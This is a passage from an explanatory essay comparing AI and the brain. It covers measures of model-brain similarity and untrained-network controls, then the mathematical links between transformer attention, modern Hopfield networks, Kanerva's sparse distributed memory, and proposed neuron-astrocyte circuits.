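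Some findings hold across different measures. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that the features many networks share are also the ones most similar to the brain, whether similarity is measured by ridge regression, ordinary regression or one-to-one matching. Feather and colleagues argue that the measures mostly agree on large trends. *Contravariance Theory* attributes some of the disagreement to the fact that RSA is sensitive to how many copies of a feature a system contains, while regression can ignore duplicates. Its theorems imply that the choice of measure matters much less for hard enough tasks, but they assume networks without redundant units, and whether brains meet that condition is unknown.

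### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Even with a reliable score, researchers need to decide what score is high enough. Feather and colleagues propose that a model should match a brain as well as one individual's brain matches another's. Their NeuroAI Turing Test applies this standard to both behaviour and internal activity. Researchers choose a measure and compute two sets of distances, one between pairs of animals or people and one between the model and each individual. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

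By this standard, models come surprisingly close in some areas. Feather and colleagues estimate that they reach about 90 per cent of the between-individual level for macaque inferior temporal cortex and mouse visual cortex. Models fall far short in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex, on a task that involves predicting how objects will move, and in hearing and language.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because having few animals and noisy recordings makes individuals look less alike, and the test becomes easier to pass. Feather and colleagues accept this but attribute the problem to the datasets, and they advise researchers to collect harder data when a model passes. The test also has the faults of whatever measure it uses. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* tries to fix this by allowing only the kind of mapping that links two animals' brains, so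 that a model is fitted to a brain no more flexibly than another animal would be.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested 47 vision models against brain scans of ten people watching short videos. On the encoding score, the best models equalled or beat the match between people in almost every visual region, but they showed no sign of doing so on RSA. Each region of the visual cortex also has a characteristic pattern of similarity to all the others, which is very stable from person to person. The researchers added the stricter requirement that a model layer resembling a region should reproduce that region's pattern, and many top-ranked models did not. They conclude that ordinary scores may be enough for choosing a model to predict brain activity, but that claims about shared algorithms need more evidence.

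### Untrained networks and other controls

A network with random weights usually matches the brain better than chance, even though it has learned nothing. Leutengger's untrained network could not recognise objects, but it scored 0.071 in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where the network trained by backpropagation scored 0.072. Training mattered only later in the visual pathway, in the inferior temporal cortex, where the trained network scored 0.020 and the untrained one 0.004.

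Much of a convolutional network's match to the brain comes from its architecture. As *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* explains, these networks have local filters, pooling and a hierarchy built in. Similar images therefore produce similar activity whatever the weights are, and a regression can combine thousands of these responses to predict brain activity. This weakens claims of convergence, because engineers copied the layers and local detectors from the visual cortex, and some of the match comes from that copying.

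The design of vision transformers is based less on the visual cortex, but Raugel and colleagues still found an average score of 0.03 before training, a third of the final 0.09. Fitting, which reweights a network's features to suit the brain data, can improve the match more than training does. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human brain responses to 62 object images. Trained networks explained 57 per cent more of the explainable variation than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by a further 124 per cent.

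So the informative number is usually the gain over an untrained network of the same design, fitted the same way. Researchers also need to rule out simple properties of the stimuli. Leutengger removed the effect of pixel similarity, which barely changed the scores. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, argue that when image features are correlated, systems that rely on different features can still predict each other. They suspect that image backgrounds explain much of the apparent match in the inferior temporal cortex. Feather and colleagues reply that this area encodes more than object categories, so a good model should predict those responses too. This addresses the objection about backgrounds but not the broader problem of confounds, which are particularly severe in language studies.

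All of this evidence is correlational. A causal test would change something inside the system. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) removed candidate mechanisms from language models' representations to see whether predictions worsened specifically for the matching brain signals. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed all of Jia's tests. This procedure changed only the model, so it would be stronger evidence to disrupt the corresponding mechanism in an animal and find the deficit that the model predicts.

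Anyone judging a claimed case of convergence can therefore ask four things:

1. Did the engineers develop the feature without taking it from the brain, and did the neuroscientists develop their model without taking it from engineering?
2. Does the match concern behaviour, representation, algorithm or learning rule, and is it with recordings or only with somebody's model?
3. Does the match survive a different measure, an untrained network and simpler explanations based on the stimuli?
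4. Has anyone intervened on the proposed mechanism in a brain and found the effect that the machine learning method predicts?

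## Transformer attention as a modern Hopfield network

The match between transformer attention and associative memory is the most mathematically exact of the claimed cases of convergence. An associative memory, such as the 1982 Hopfield network, retrieves a whole stored pattern from a partial or noisy cue. In 2020, a group in Linz, Austria, showed that the formula for one step of an updated Hopfield network is almost identical to the attention formula that engineers had published in 2017. The group matched attention to a model of memory and did not compare it with brain recordings. How much the match supports premise 2 depends on how much of a transformer it covers and on how the two formulas came to agree.

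### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word in a sequence starts as a list of numbers, and three learned matrices turn that list into a query, a key and a value. Q holds all the queries, one per row, and K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. The product QKᵀ, where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, is a table of scores. The entry in row 5, column 2 is the dot product of the fifth word's query and the second word's key, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers across the row. Multiplying the weights by V then gives a weighted average of the values for each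 word.

The remaining symbol, d, is the length of each query and key, which was 64 in the original model. If the entries of a query and a key vary independently with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. Without the division by √d, typical scores would therefore be around 8 in size. Since e⁸ is nearly 3,000, the softmax would often put almost all the weight on one word, and the slopes that gradient descent relies on would become tiny.

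*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes attention as a memory that finds items by their content. The work on Hopfield networks makes this comparison exact.

### The 1982 network and its limits

John Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) described a memory made of many simple, equivalent units. Each of its d neurons is either on (+1) or off (−1), and every pair has a connection. To store a set of patterns, the network sets the connection between neurons i and j to

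wᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢxⱼ

where the sum runs over the patterns and xᵢ is neuron i's value in each of them. This is a Hebbian rule. Neurons that agree in a pattern get a more positive connection, and neurons that disagree get a more negative one. To retrieve a pattern, the network starts in the state given by the cue and updates one neuron at a time:

ξᵢ ← sign(Σ wᵢⱼξⱼ)

Here ξ is the current state and the sum runs over the other neurons. If the network has stored only the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) and the cue is (+1, +1, −1, +1), the last neuron starts out wrong. The connections to it from the first three neurons are −1, −1 and +1, so its input is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. It therefore flips to −1, and the state matches the stored pattern.

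No update can raise a quantity that physicists would call the network's energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼξᵢξⱼ

The energy is like a landscape with the stored patterns at the bottoms of valleys. The cue is like a ball on a hillside that rolls into a nearby valley.

Recall becomes less reliable as the network stores more patterns. When the network is in a stored state, that pattern pushes every neuron towards its correct value with a strength of about d. Each of the other patterns adds a push in a random direction, typically of size √d, so M of them together add about √(Md). When M is 0.14d, the random part is about 0.37d, and it overwhelms the correct push for fewer than one neuron in 200. With many more patterns, the errors multiply. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2016) describes how neighbouring memories then merge into an energy minimum that matches none of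 them.

A network of 1,000 neurons can therefore store about 140 random patterns if a few neurons can be wrong on retrieval. If retrieval has to be perfect, the limit falls to about 72, based on the formula d/(2 ln d), where d is the number of neurons. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues, 2017) quotes this formula from earlier work.

### Steeper energies

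Putting the Hebbian connections into the energy gives a more revealing form:

E = −½ Σ (xₘ·ξ)²

The sum now runs over the stored patterns, and xₘ·ξ is the overlap between pattern m and the current state, which is the number of neurons that agree minus the number that disagree. Krotov and Hopfield blamed the low capacity on the square. The energy falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory, so several memories contribute similar amounts. They replaced the square with a steeper function F:

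E = −Σ F(xₘ·ξ)

Suppose a cue has an overlap of 80 with the right memory and 20 with a wrong one. The right memory contributes 16 times as much to the energy with F(x) = x², 64 times as much with x³, and 256 times as much with x⁴. With a steeper function, it takes more wrong memories to outweigh the right one. For F(x) = xⁿ, capacity grows in proportion to dⁿ⁻¹, where d is the number of neurons. With 1,000 neurons and n = 3, the formula for perfect recall gives about 24,000 patterns.

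In their smallest example, three neurons store four memories, which are the rows of the "exclusive or" table. The third value in each row is +1 if the first two differ and −1 if they match. Given the inputs +1 and −1, the network must compute the third value. Setting it to +1 gives overlaps of −1, −1, 3 and −1 with the four memories, and setting it to −1 gives 1, −3, 1 and 1. The squares add up to 12 either way, so the 1982 network cannot distinguish the two values. The cubes add up to 24 for +1 and −24 for −1, so the steeper network correctly outputs +1.

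Demircigil and colleagues used F(x) = eˣ and proved that capacity then grows exponentially with the number of neurons d, up to about 2^(d/2). Capacity is lower when the network must correct more errors. For d = 100, the formula gives roughly 100 million patterns if a tenth of the neurons in a cue are wrong, and about 700 if a quarter are wrong. The 1982 network would store about 14. The theorem holds for very large d, so the theorem's figures for d = 100 only illustrate the trade-off.

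The result holds for more than one energy function. *Yet another exponential Hopfield model* (2025) starts from a different exponential energy, and its capacity still grows exponentially when each memory has to attract cues from further away. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) distinguishes the load at which a typical pattern can be retrieved from the load at which every pattern can. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) extends the higher-power approach to patterns with few active neurons, which are common in the brain. A tutorial, *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), states the general rule that sharper energy peaks around the memories increase capacity.

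As these gains made the Hopfield network more like attention, they also moved it away from known neurobiology. The 1982 energy function needs only connections between pairs of neurons, which synapses provide. The later functions use cubes or exponentials, which involve interactions among three or more neurons at once. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) calls such interactions challenging for biological circuits and avoids them by adding hidden neurons. This is one of several proposals for how a brain might implement such a network.

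### From energy to attention

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks Is All You Need*, wanted a Hopfield network that could serve as a layer inside a deep network. Gradient descent needs smooth functions, so neurons restricted to +1 and −1 would not do. They let the state and the patterns take any values, took the logarithm of the exponential energy, and added a term that stops the state from growing without limit:

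E = −(1/β) ln Σ exp(β xₘ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + constant

The log-sum-exp expression, (1/β) ln Σ exp(…), is a smooth approximation of the largest overlap. The approximation gets closer as β increases.

To find a rule that lowers this energy, notice that its first term curves downwards everywhere and its second curves upwards, like a bowl. The method that Ramsauer and colleagues use replaces the first term with its tangent at the current state and jumps to the lowest point of the result. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-sum-exp is

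Σ xₘ exp(β xₘ·ξ) / Σ exp(β xₘ·ξ) = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

where X has the stored patterns as its columns. The slope of ½ ξ·ξ is just ξ. At the lowest point the two slopes cancel, so

new ξ = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The tangent touches the first term at the current state and lies above it everywhere else, so the true energy of the new state can't be higher than that of the old one.

This rule compares a state with all the stored patterns, turns the scores into weights, and returns a weighted average. The parts correspond as follows:

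| Modern Hopfield network | Transformer attention |
|---|---|
| Current state ξ | Query |
| Stored patterns, the columns of X | Keys, the rows of K |
| Overlaps Xᵀξ | Scores, one row of QKᵀ |
| Sharpness β | 1/√d |
| Weighted average of the patterns | Weighted average of the values |

With one query per row and β = 1/√d, the update for a whole sentence is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)K, which returns averages of the keys. Multiplying by another learned matrix W gives softmax(QKᵀ/√d)KW, and writing V for KW gives the attention formula. The learned projections that produce the queries and keys don't affect the derivation, because they only determine which vectors the memory works with. Removing the softmax, which the steeper energy added, leaves XXᵀξ, the 1982 update just before the sign function.

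The dates matter for judging whether this is convergence. Krotov and Hopfield published in 2016, and Demircigil and colleagues in February 2017, four months before the transformer. They arrived at exponential weighting by trying to store more patterns, while the engineers inherited theirs from translation networks, so the two groups seem to have reached that idea separately. The logarithm and the bowl-shaped term came in 2020, from machine learning researchers who knew the transformer well and were designing a layer for deep networks. They describe the match as surprising, but it would be more impressive if somebody had written down their energy function before 2017. Krotov and Hopfield's work also had ties to engineering, since their paper is partly about deep learning and shows that one update of their network is equivalent to a feedforward network with one hidden layer.

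### A worked example

Suppose the memory holds three patterns, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1), and the cue is (0.9, 0.1), a noisy version of the first. The overlaps are 0.9, 0.78 and −0.1. The result depends on β:

| β | Weights on the three patterns | State after one update | State after many updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.31 | (0.62, −0.11) | (0.61, −0.12) |
| 5 | 0.64, 0.35, under 0.01 | (0.93, 0.21) | (0.90, 0.30) |
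| 50 | over 0.99, under 0.01, under 0.01 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 0.00) |

At the lowest β, the network ends up near the plain average of the patterns, (0.60, −0.13). At the highest β, it retrieves the first pattern cleanly in one step. In between, it rejects the third pattern but can't separate the first two, which are similar, so it eventually settles at their midpoint. Ramsauer and colleagues call such a resting point a metastable state.

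The outcome depends on both β and a pattern's separation, which is its overlap with itself minus its largest overlap with any other pattern. The first pattern's separation is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the error after one update shrinks exponentially as β times the separation grows. In the example, that product is 10 at the highest β and 1 at the middle one.

A transformer fixes β at 1/√d, which is 0.125 for d = 64, but training can still reduce blurring by making the queries and keys longer, which scales up the scores exactly as a higher β would. Each layer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called heads. Each head has its own projections, so it can learn its own sharpness.

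Ramsauer and colleagues also prove that the number of random patterns their network can store grows exponentially with the dimension d. Their bound is loose at small sizes. In the two settings they list, it guarantees only about 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and 11 in 75. The real capacity may be much higher, but exponential growth in the guarantee doesn't imply that a small network can store many patterns.

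### What heads in trained models do

If attention is memory retrieval, we can ask what the heads of a trained model retrieve. Ramsauer and colleagues studied BERT, a Google language model that learned by filling in missing words. For each head, they found the smallest number of tokens (words or word fragments) that together receive 90 per cent of the attention. They used the median of this number over many sequences to sort the heads into four classes. The counts below are for sequences of 512 tokens.

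| Class | Words needed for 90 per cent of the weight | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| I: nearly global average | More than 256 | The first layers |
| II: large metastable state | 65 to 256 | Middle layers, especially 3 to 5 |
| III: medium metastable state | 17 to 64 | The last layers |
| IV: small metastable state or single pattern | 16 or fewer | Middle layers, especially 6 to 8 |

Much of BERT's attention is therefore averaging, and retrieval of a single item is only part of class IV. Ramsauer and colleagues suggest that the broadest heads could do without queries and keys. A fixed, bell-shaped average over positions would need 1,024 adjustable numbers per head instead of 98,304. They also suspect that the medium heads in the last layers collect the information needed for the task.

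Ramsauer and colleagues also followed a smaller BERT through training. Many heads in its middle layers switched to the sharpest class after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the loss took its second large drop, and changed very little afterwards. The timing suggests that sharp retrieval is useful, but they leave open whether it is only an artefact, which might even be harmful.

The labels need some caution because a metastable state is where a network comes to rest after repeated updates, and each BERT head performs only one update. The classes describe how widely a head spreads its weights in that single step. One could have measured this spread without Hopfield networks, although the theory does explain why the weights might spread in these ways.

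### Where the match stops

A Hopfield network repeats its update until the state stops changing, while a transformer layer applies the update once. The difference hardly matters for well-separated patterns, because one update brings the state almost all the way to where it would settle. It does matter in the example at β = 5, where one update leaves the state closer to the first pattern, as the cue was, but further updates remove that bias. A language model that averages over many words may do better without settling, because a settled state can lose information about the cue.

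The separate projection of keys and values is a more serious difference. The Hopfield update returns a mixture of the same patterns that it compared with the cue. Attention compares the query with the keys but returns a mixture of the values, which is useful when the information that identifies an item differs from the information to be retrieved. An exact match therefore requires special conditions. According to Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, the Hopfield update equals attention with a single head whose projections leave the vectors unchanged. If the keys and values are unrelated, the proof that each step lowers the energy no longer applies.

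The two systems also differ in what counts as a memory. The 1982 network stores patterns in its connections, where they stay between retrievals. A transformer computes its keys and values from its input text, and each layer computes new ones from the previous layer's output. In this respect, attention is more like a scratchpad than long-term memory. The model's long-term knowledge is in its weights, which are learned by backpropagation rather than a Hebbian rule. The equivalence therefore covers how memory is read but not how the model learns, and brain-like AGI, as defined here, has to match the brain in both. Ramsauer and colleagues did build one layer that keeps a fixed set of stored patterns, but it is a new component, not part of ordinary self-attention.

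Attention is only one part of the transformer. In Vaswani and colleagues' design, each layer also has a feedforward network that processes the output of attention separately at every position. In the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, this network has about twice as many weights as attention does. The design also includes position codes, connections that carry a layer's input past it, and steps that rescale the activity. Some of these parts can be partly interpreted in terms of memory. For example, Santos and colleagues give the rescaling step its own energy function. But nobody has derived the whole trained model from a single associative memory. The comparison with the hippocampus builds on the equivalence between attention and Hopfield networks, but it also needs a theory of location.

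### Changing the dynamics and the energy

A transformer corresponds to a Hopfield network only under simplifying assumptions, so researchers can drop an assumption and see whether a better transformer results. A fuller version of the modern Hopfield network has a second group of "hidden" neurons that hold the overlaps between the state and the memories. Attention follows if these neurons respond instantly. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) instead lets them respond gradually, so they retain some of their earlier activity. In a transformer, this means each layer blends its own attention scores with those of earlier layers before applying the softmax.

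Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-2 with the change lowered its perplexity from 22.87 to 20.70 in the small version and from 20.85 to 19.61 in the medium one. In models based on the newer LLaMA design, the gains were much smaller, for example from 14.49 to 14.29. On a test with 100 categories of images, the largest vision model improved from 72.9 to 75.8 per cent, but the smallest got worse. Part of the benefit seems to come from keeping the words' representations distinct, which tend to become nearly identical in deep transformers.

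This is decent evidence that the Hopfield picture can guide engineering, although others had already reused attention scores across layers for purely technical reasons. It doesn't turn a transformer into a network that settles into a stable state, because every layer still has its own weights, and Masumura and Taki note that their unequal key and value matrices violate the assumption used to show that the energy falls.

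Other researchers have changed the energy itself. The softmax never gives any pattern a weight of exactly zero, so Ramsauer and colleagues' network retrieves only a close approximation of a memory. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) replaces the softmax with functions that can output exact zeros. One of them, sparsemax, gives all the weight to a pattern if its score, after multiplication by β, is at least 1 higher than every other. In the worked example with β = 10, the scaled scores are 9, 7.8 and −1. The softmax gives the second pattern a weight of 23 per cent, whereas sparsemax returns the first pattern exactly. Capacity remains exponential. The group's later paper, *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, treats the 1982 network, the polynomial and exponential versions and Ramsauer and colleagues' network as special cases of one family of energies.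 Softmax attention is therefore one of many retrieval rules consistent with the theory of associative memory.

Softmax attention is also a form of kernel regression, which statisticians have used since the 1960s to draw smooth curves through scattered data. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) builds on this connection. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new point by averaging the known values, giving more weight to nearby points. When queries and keys all have length 1, the squared distance between a query q and a key k is 2 − 2q·k, so weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve are exactly softmax weights. Sparsemax corresponds to a curve that drops to zero at a finite distance.

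Engineers, memory theorists and statisticians all arrived at one formula, which fits premise 3, that hard problems have few good solutions. This also makes the match less informative about the brain, because almost any system that looks things up by similarity and averages what it finds will have roughly this form. Such systems can still differ in details, such as how many memories contribute to one act of recall, and on these the transformer may not be the closest match to the brain. Santos and colleagues cite evidence that retrieval in the neocortex draws on a fairly small set of well-separated memories. If so, the sparse variants are closer to the brain than the softmax that Vaswani and colleagues chose.

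## Sparse distributed memory and how neurons could compute attention

Attention also resembles sparse distributed memory, a mathematical model of human long-term memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. The model is older than Hopfield networks with steep energy functions, and it has a candidate location in the brain. In one respect it is closer to attention than a Hopfield network is, because it can match a cue against one pattern and return another, as attention does with keys and values.

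### Kanerva's memory

*Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) presents the design as a generalisation of ordinary computer memory. A computer with a million memory locations needs 20-bit addresses, and it stores each item in exactly one location. Kanerva wanted addresses long enough to describe a concept or a moment of experience, so that similar experiences would have similar addresses. His standard example uses 1,000-bit addresses. Nobody could build a location for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible addresses, so the memory has a million locations, each with a randomly chosen address.

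The distance between two addresses is their Hamming distance, the number of bits at which they differ. Two random 1,000-bit addresses differ at about 500 bits, so a new address practically never coincides with an existing location. The memory therefore uses all the locations in the neighbourhood:

1. To write a word, it activates every location within a fixed radius of the word's address. With a radius of 451 bits, that is about 1,070 of the million.
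2. Each location has 1,000 counters, one for each bit of a word. An activated location raises a counter by one if the word has a 1 in that place and lowers it by one if the word has a 0. Later words change the same counters, so a location holds the running total of everything written to it.
3. To read, the memory activates every location within the same radius of the cue and adds up their counters, bit by bit. It outputs a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere.

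Suppose the memory holds 10,000 random words, each stored at its own address, and the cue is a stored word with 100 of its bits wrong. About 286 of the activated locations also received the right word, so the totals contain 286 copies of it. Each of the other words contributes about one stray copy. These mostly cancel out, leaving a random error of about 150 in each total. The output therefore matches the right word at roughly 97 per cent of the bits, with about 30 wrong instead of 100. Using the output as the cue for a second read removes nearly all the remaining errors. If the first cue has too many wrong bits, each read makes it worse. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, put the limit for this memory at 188 wrong bits.

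Kanerva also describes a memory that holds nine noisy pictures of a circle, each with a fifth of its bits wrong. A tenth noisy picture retrieves a circle cleaner than any of them. In another example, each word in a sequence is stored with the previous word as its address, so a cue from the middle retrieves the words after it in order, much as a few notes can bring back a tune.

### From overlapping spheres to the softmax

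The activated locations fill a sphere in the space of addresses. A word is written throughout the sphere around its own address, and a cue reads from the sphere around itself, so the word's weight in the result is the number of locations in both spheres. Bricken and Pehlevan calculated this overlap for Kanerva's parameters:

| Distance between cue and stored address (bits) | Expected locations in the overlap |
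|---|---|
| 0 | 1,072 |
| 50 | 477 |
| 100 | 286 |
| 150 | 174 |
| 200 | 103 |
| 300 | 32 |
| 400 | 8 |
| 500 | 1 |

As the distance grows from 50 to 200 bits, every additional 50 bits shrinks the overlap by about 40 per cent. A constant percentage drop is exponential decay, but the overlap falls faster at very small and at large distances, so the decay is only approximately exponential. It has this shape because counting the addresses in the overlap involves binomial coefficients, which follow a bell curve when addresses are long, and the formula for a bell curve contains an exponential.

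To get from here to attention, Bricken and Pehlevan replace binary addresses with lists of ordinary numbers, scaled so that every query q and key k has length 1. The Hamming distance then corresponds to (n/2)(1 − q·k), where n is the number of dimensions. If the overlap shrinks as exp(−a × distance), then

weight ≈ constant × exp(β q·k), with β = an/2

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights cancels the constant and leaves the softmax. For Kanerva's parameters, a is about 0.01 and β is about 5. No part of the memory calculates an exponential. Each location only has to be active or inactive, which is much easier for a neuron.

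### Do trained transformers fit the model?

The derivation requires queries and keys of length 1 and a β that suits the radius. Standard transformers rescale their activity between layers but don't fix these lengths. Bricken and Pehlevan therefore looked first at a variant, Query-Key Normalization, which fixes them and learns β during training. In models trained on five translation tasks, the attention heads had learned β values between 10 and 25.

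Bricken and Pehlevan calculated that the best radius for a 64-dimensional memory is 15 bits for tolerating noisy cues, 11 for retrieving reliably from perfect cues, and 5 for storing as many items as possible. A smaller radius means a larger β, which reaches 35.5 for the storage goal. The learned β values fall among the values for these three goals. GPT-2 has no separate β, so they estimated an effective one from its largest query-key scores on eight texts. Nearly all the estimates were between 3 and 12, but they are probably too low, because the texts may not have produced the largest possible scores.

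This is fairly weak support. The three goals allow a wide range of values, and any useful attention head needs a β high enough to weight some words more than others and low enough for training to work. The reference points also assume that patterns are random, which isn't true of a transformer's keys, and that there are 2⁶⁴ storage locations, far more than the brain has cells. Bricken and Pehlevan call them a weak reference for the same reason. They add that the theory "predicted" Query-Key Normalization, but engineers had published that method in 2020, and its improvements were modest.

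The approximation breaks down in a few situations. If a stored address is more than two radii from the cue, the spheres don't meet and the word gets no weight, while the softmax always gives it some. This rarely matters, since the softmax weight is tiny by then, but retrieval collapsed in simulations that combined a radius of 5 with very noisy cues. A shortage of locations is more serious, because the overlap has to be a whole number of locations and small differences in weight disappear. With 1,000 bits and a million locations, only one of the six radii Bricken and Pehlevan tried worked well, while the softmax version, which has no such limit, worked for most of them.

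On raw images of handwritten digits, the softmax and the overlapping spheres still agreed closely, but both recalled the images poorly because thousands of similar digits match the same cue. Learning a projection of the images into 64 dimensions, as a transformer learns its queries and keys, fixed this for the training images but worked poorly on new ones.

### The cerebellum

Kanerva's memory makes unusual demands on wiring. Every location must see the same address, keep its own set of adjustable counters, and send its contents down shared output lines. The cerebellum has cells that could meet all three:

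| Part of the memory | Proposed counterpart |
|---|---|
| Address or cue | Activity in the mossy fibres, which bring in signals from elsewhere |
| Storage location | A granule cell, which fires if the signal is close enough to its own address |
| Counters | The granule cell's synapses with thousands of Purkinje cells, along one very long fibre |
| Word to write | Activity in the climbing fibres, which changes those synapses when it coincides with granule cell activity |
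| Adding up and deciding each bit | A Purkinje cell, which fires if its total input is high enough |

The anatomy on the right is well established, as is the change in these synapses when climbing fibres and granule cells fire together. The mushroom body, a part of the fruit fly's brain, has a very similar layout. Bricken and Pehlevan say that Kanerva developed the memory independently of neuroanatomy. However, David Marr (who also devised the three levels of description) and James Albus had already proposed similar memories as models of the cerebellum, and Kanerva (1989) says that, of the earlier cerebellar models, these two most resemble his own. If he didn't draw on their work, he reached much the same design through an abstract theory of memory as they did by modelling the cerebellum.

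The idea that the cerebellum uses this wiring as Kanerva's memory would is still a conjecture. A granule cell has only a few dendrites, so it can't compare a whole address with its own. A later version of the model avoids this problem by having each location check only a few bits of the address. Nobody has satisfactorily explained what information the mossy and climbing fibres carry, or how their signals arrive with the right timing to change a synapse. The model also doesn't account for the ability of Purkinje cells to store the time interval associated with a memory.

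Even if the mapping is right, the cerebellum might not be the best counterpart for attention. Its synapses keep what they have learned, whereas attention's keys and values last only for one text. Bricken and Pehlevan point out that a transformer's feedforward layers hold lasting memories. In one experiment they cite, engineers replaced these layers with a fixed set of learned keys and values, and the model performed just as well. So on Kanerva's account, the cerebellum resembles a feedforward layer at least as much as attention over a text.

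### Why attention looks hard for neurons

Buonomano objected to attention as a brain mechanism because it multiplies one set of activities by another. An ordinary synapse multiplies a signal by the synapse's strength, which is roughly fixed from one moment to the next. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both change with every word.

König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, note that neuroscientists have long used multiplication in their models, for example to describe how paying attention to a stimulus scales up a neuron's response, so multiplication alone is not a decisive problem. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, identify a harder problem, which is that a synapse can only respond to what is happening nearby at the time. A transformer's attention compares every word with every other, including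 words that arrived earlier, and then divides by a total over all of them.

One option is to store the keys in synapses. Comparing a query with a key then becomes the ordinary multiplication of a signal by a synaptic strength. The circuit still needs a way to store the keys quickly and a way to do the division.

### Feature neurons and memory neurons

Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, set out to remove the interactions among three or more neurons that steep energy functions seem to require. They first estimated how much a network can store. A network of N neurons has at most about N² synapses, each holding a few bits, and a memory takes about N bits to describe. The network can therefore store only about N unrelated memories, so one with a much larger capacity needs additional neurons.

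Their network has feature neurons, which hold the current state, and memory neurons, one for each stored pattern. Synapses run only between the two groups, and the strengths of a memory neuron's synapses spell out its pattern. The signal reaching memory neuron m is therefore

hₘ = Σ ξₘᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the output of feature neuron i and ξₘᵢ is the strength of the synapse between them. This sum is the overlap between the state and the pattern. The memory neurons pass their overlaps through a steep function and send the results back through synapses of the same strengths, which rebuilds a weighted mixture of patterns in the feature neurons. If the steep function is a softmax and the memory neurons respond much faster than the feature neurons, the network reproduces Ramsauer and colleagues' update, and so attention. Someone who observed only the feature neurons would see what looks like an interaction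 among many neurons at once.

Krotov and Hopfield define biological plausibility narrowly, as the absence of such many-way synapses. They acknowledge that their model implausibly assumes that the synapse from one neuron to another has exactly the same strength as the synapse running back. The softmax also makes each memory neuron's output depend on all the others, and the model doesn't include a circuit for that. Capacity is no longer exponential in any useful sense, because every new memory needs its own neuron. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) makes the related point that having exponentially many stable states doesn't mean a fixed number of synapses can hold exponentially many arbitrary memories.

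*Neural Learning Rules from Associative Networks Theory* (2025) raises a different concern. In the 1982 network, each synapse reflects all the stored patterns at once, an interpretation that made the theory useful in biology. Krotov and Hopfield give up this interpretation, since each synapse in their network holds one element of one memory. Their paper shows that a network with ordinary two-way synapses can perform attention, but it includes no evidence that a brain contains such a network.

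### Astrocytes

Krotov and Hopfield left out the circuit for the division. Kozachkov and colleagues propose that astrocytes perform it. Astrocytes are brain cells that respond to nearby neurons with changes in their calcium levels rather than by firing electrical pulses. A single human astrocyte can contact between 270,000 and 2 million synapses, so it is well placed to add up activity over a wide area.

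Their circuit has a hidden layer of neurons that turns any input x into a pattern of activity φ(x), chosen so that φ(k)·φ(q) is approximately exp(k·q). Neurons whose responses are cosines or exponentials of random mixtures of their inputs will do, as long as there are enough of them. The circuit then works in two phases:

1. While writing, it takes in the words one at a time. Hebbian learning adds each word's value, multiplied by φ(k), to the synapses leaving the hidden layer. The links from neurons to the astrocyte separately add up φ(k) over all the words.
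2. While reading, it sends φ(q) through both sets of connections. The synapses deliver Σ v exp(k·q), the values weighted by their matches, and the astrocyte's calcium level settles at Σ exp(k·q). The astrocyte weakens the synapses in proportion to that level, which divides the first sum by the second.

If two words match the query with scores of 2 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.4 and 1. The synapses deliver 7.4 parts of the first word's value and 1 part of the second's, and the astrocyte divides the total by 8.4. The output is 88 per cent the first value and 12 per cent the second, the same weights that the softmax gives.

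Kozachkov and colleagues copied weights from a small language model and a vision transformer into simulated circuits of this kind. The output generally came close to that of a real transformer block once the hidden layer was 5 to 10 times as wide as the list of numbers that represents a word. The simulations confirm the mathematics but contain no data from brains. Some of the required biology exists. For example, astrocytes in the hypothalamus can scale many synapses by a common factor. The proposal is weakest on speed, because the links from neurons to astrocytes must change within the time it takes to hear a word. Researchers have seen these links change, but not in under a second. An inhibitory neuron could do the division instead, but neuroscientists disagree about whether this kind of inhibition divides.

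A follow-up, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, describes a related network that settles into states approximating the output of attention. Its simulations suggest that this kind of memory doesn't strictly need matching synapses in both directions, which eases one concern about Krotov and Hopfield's network.

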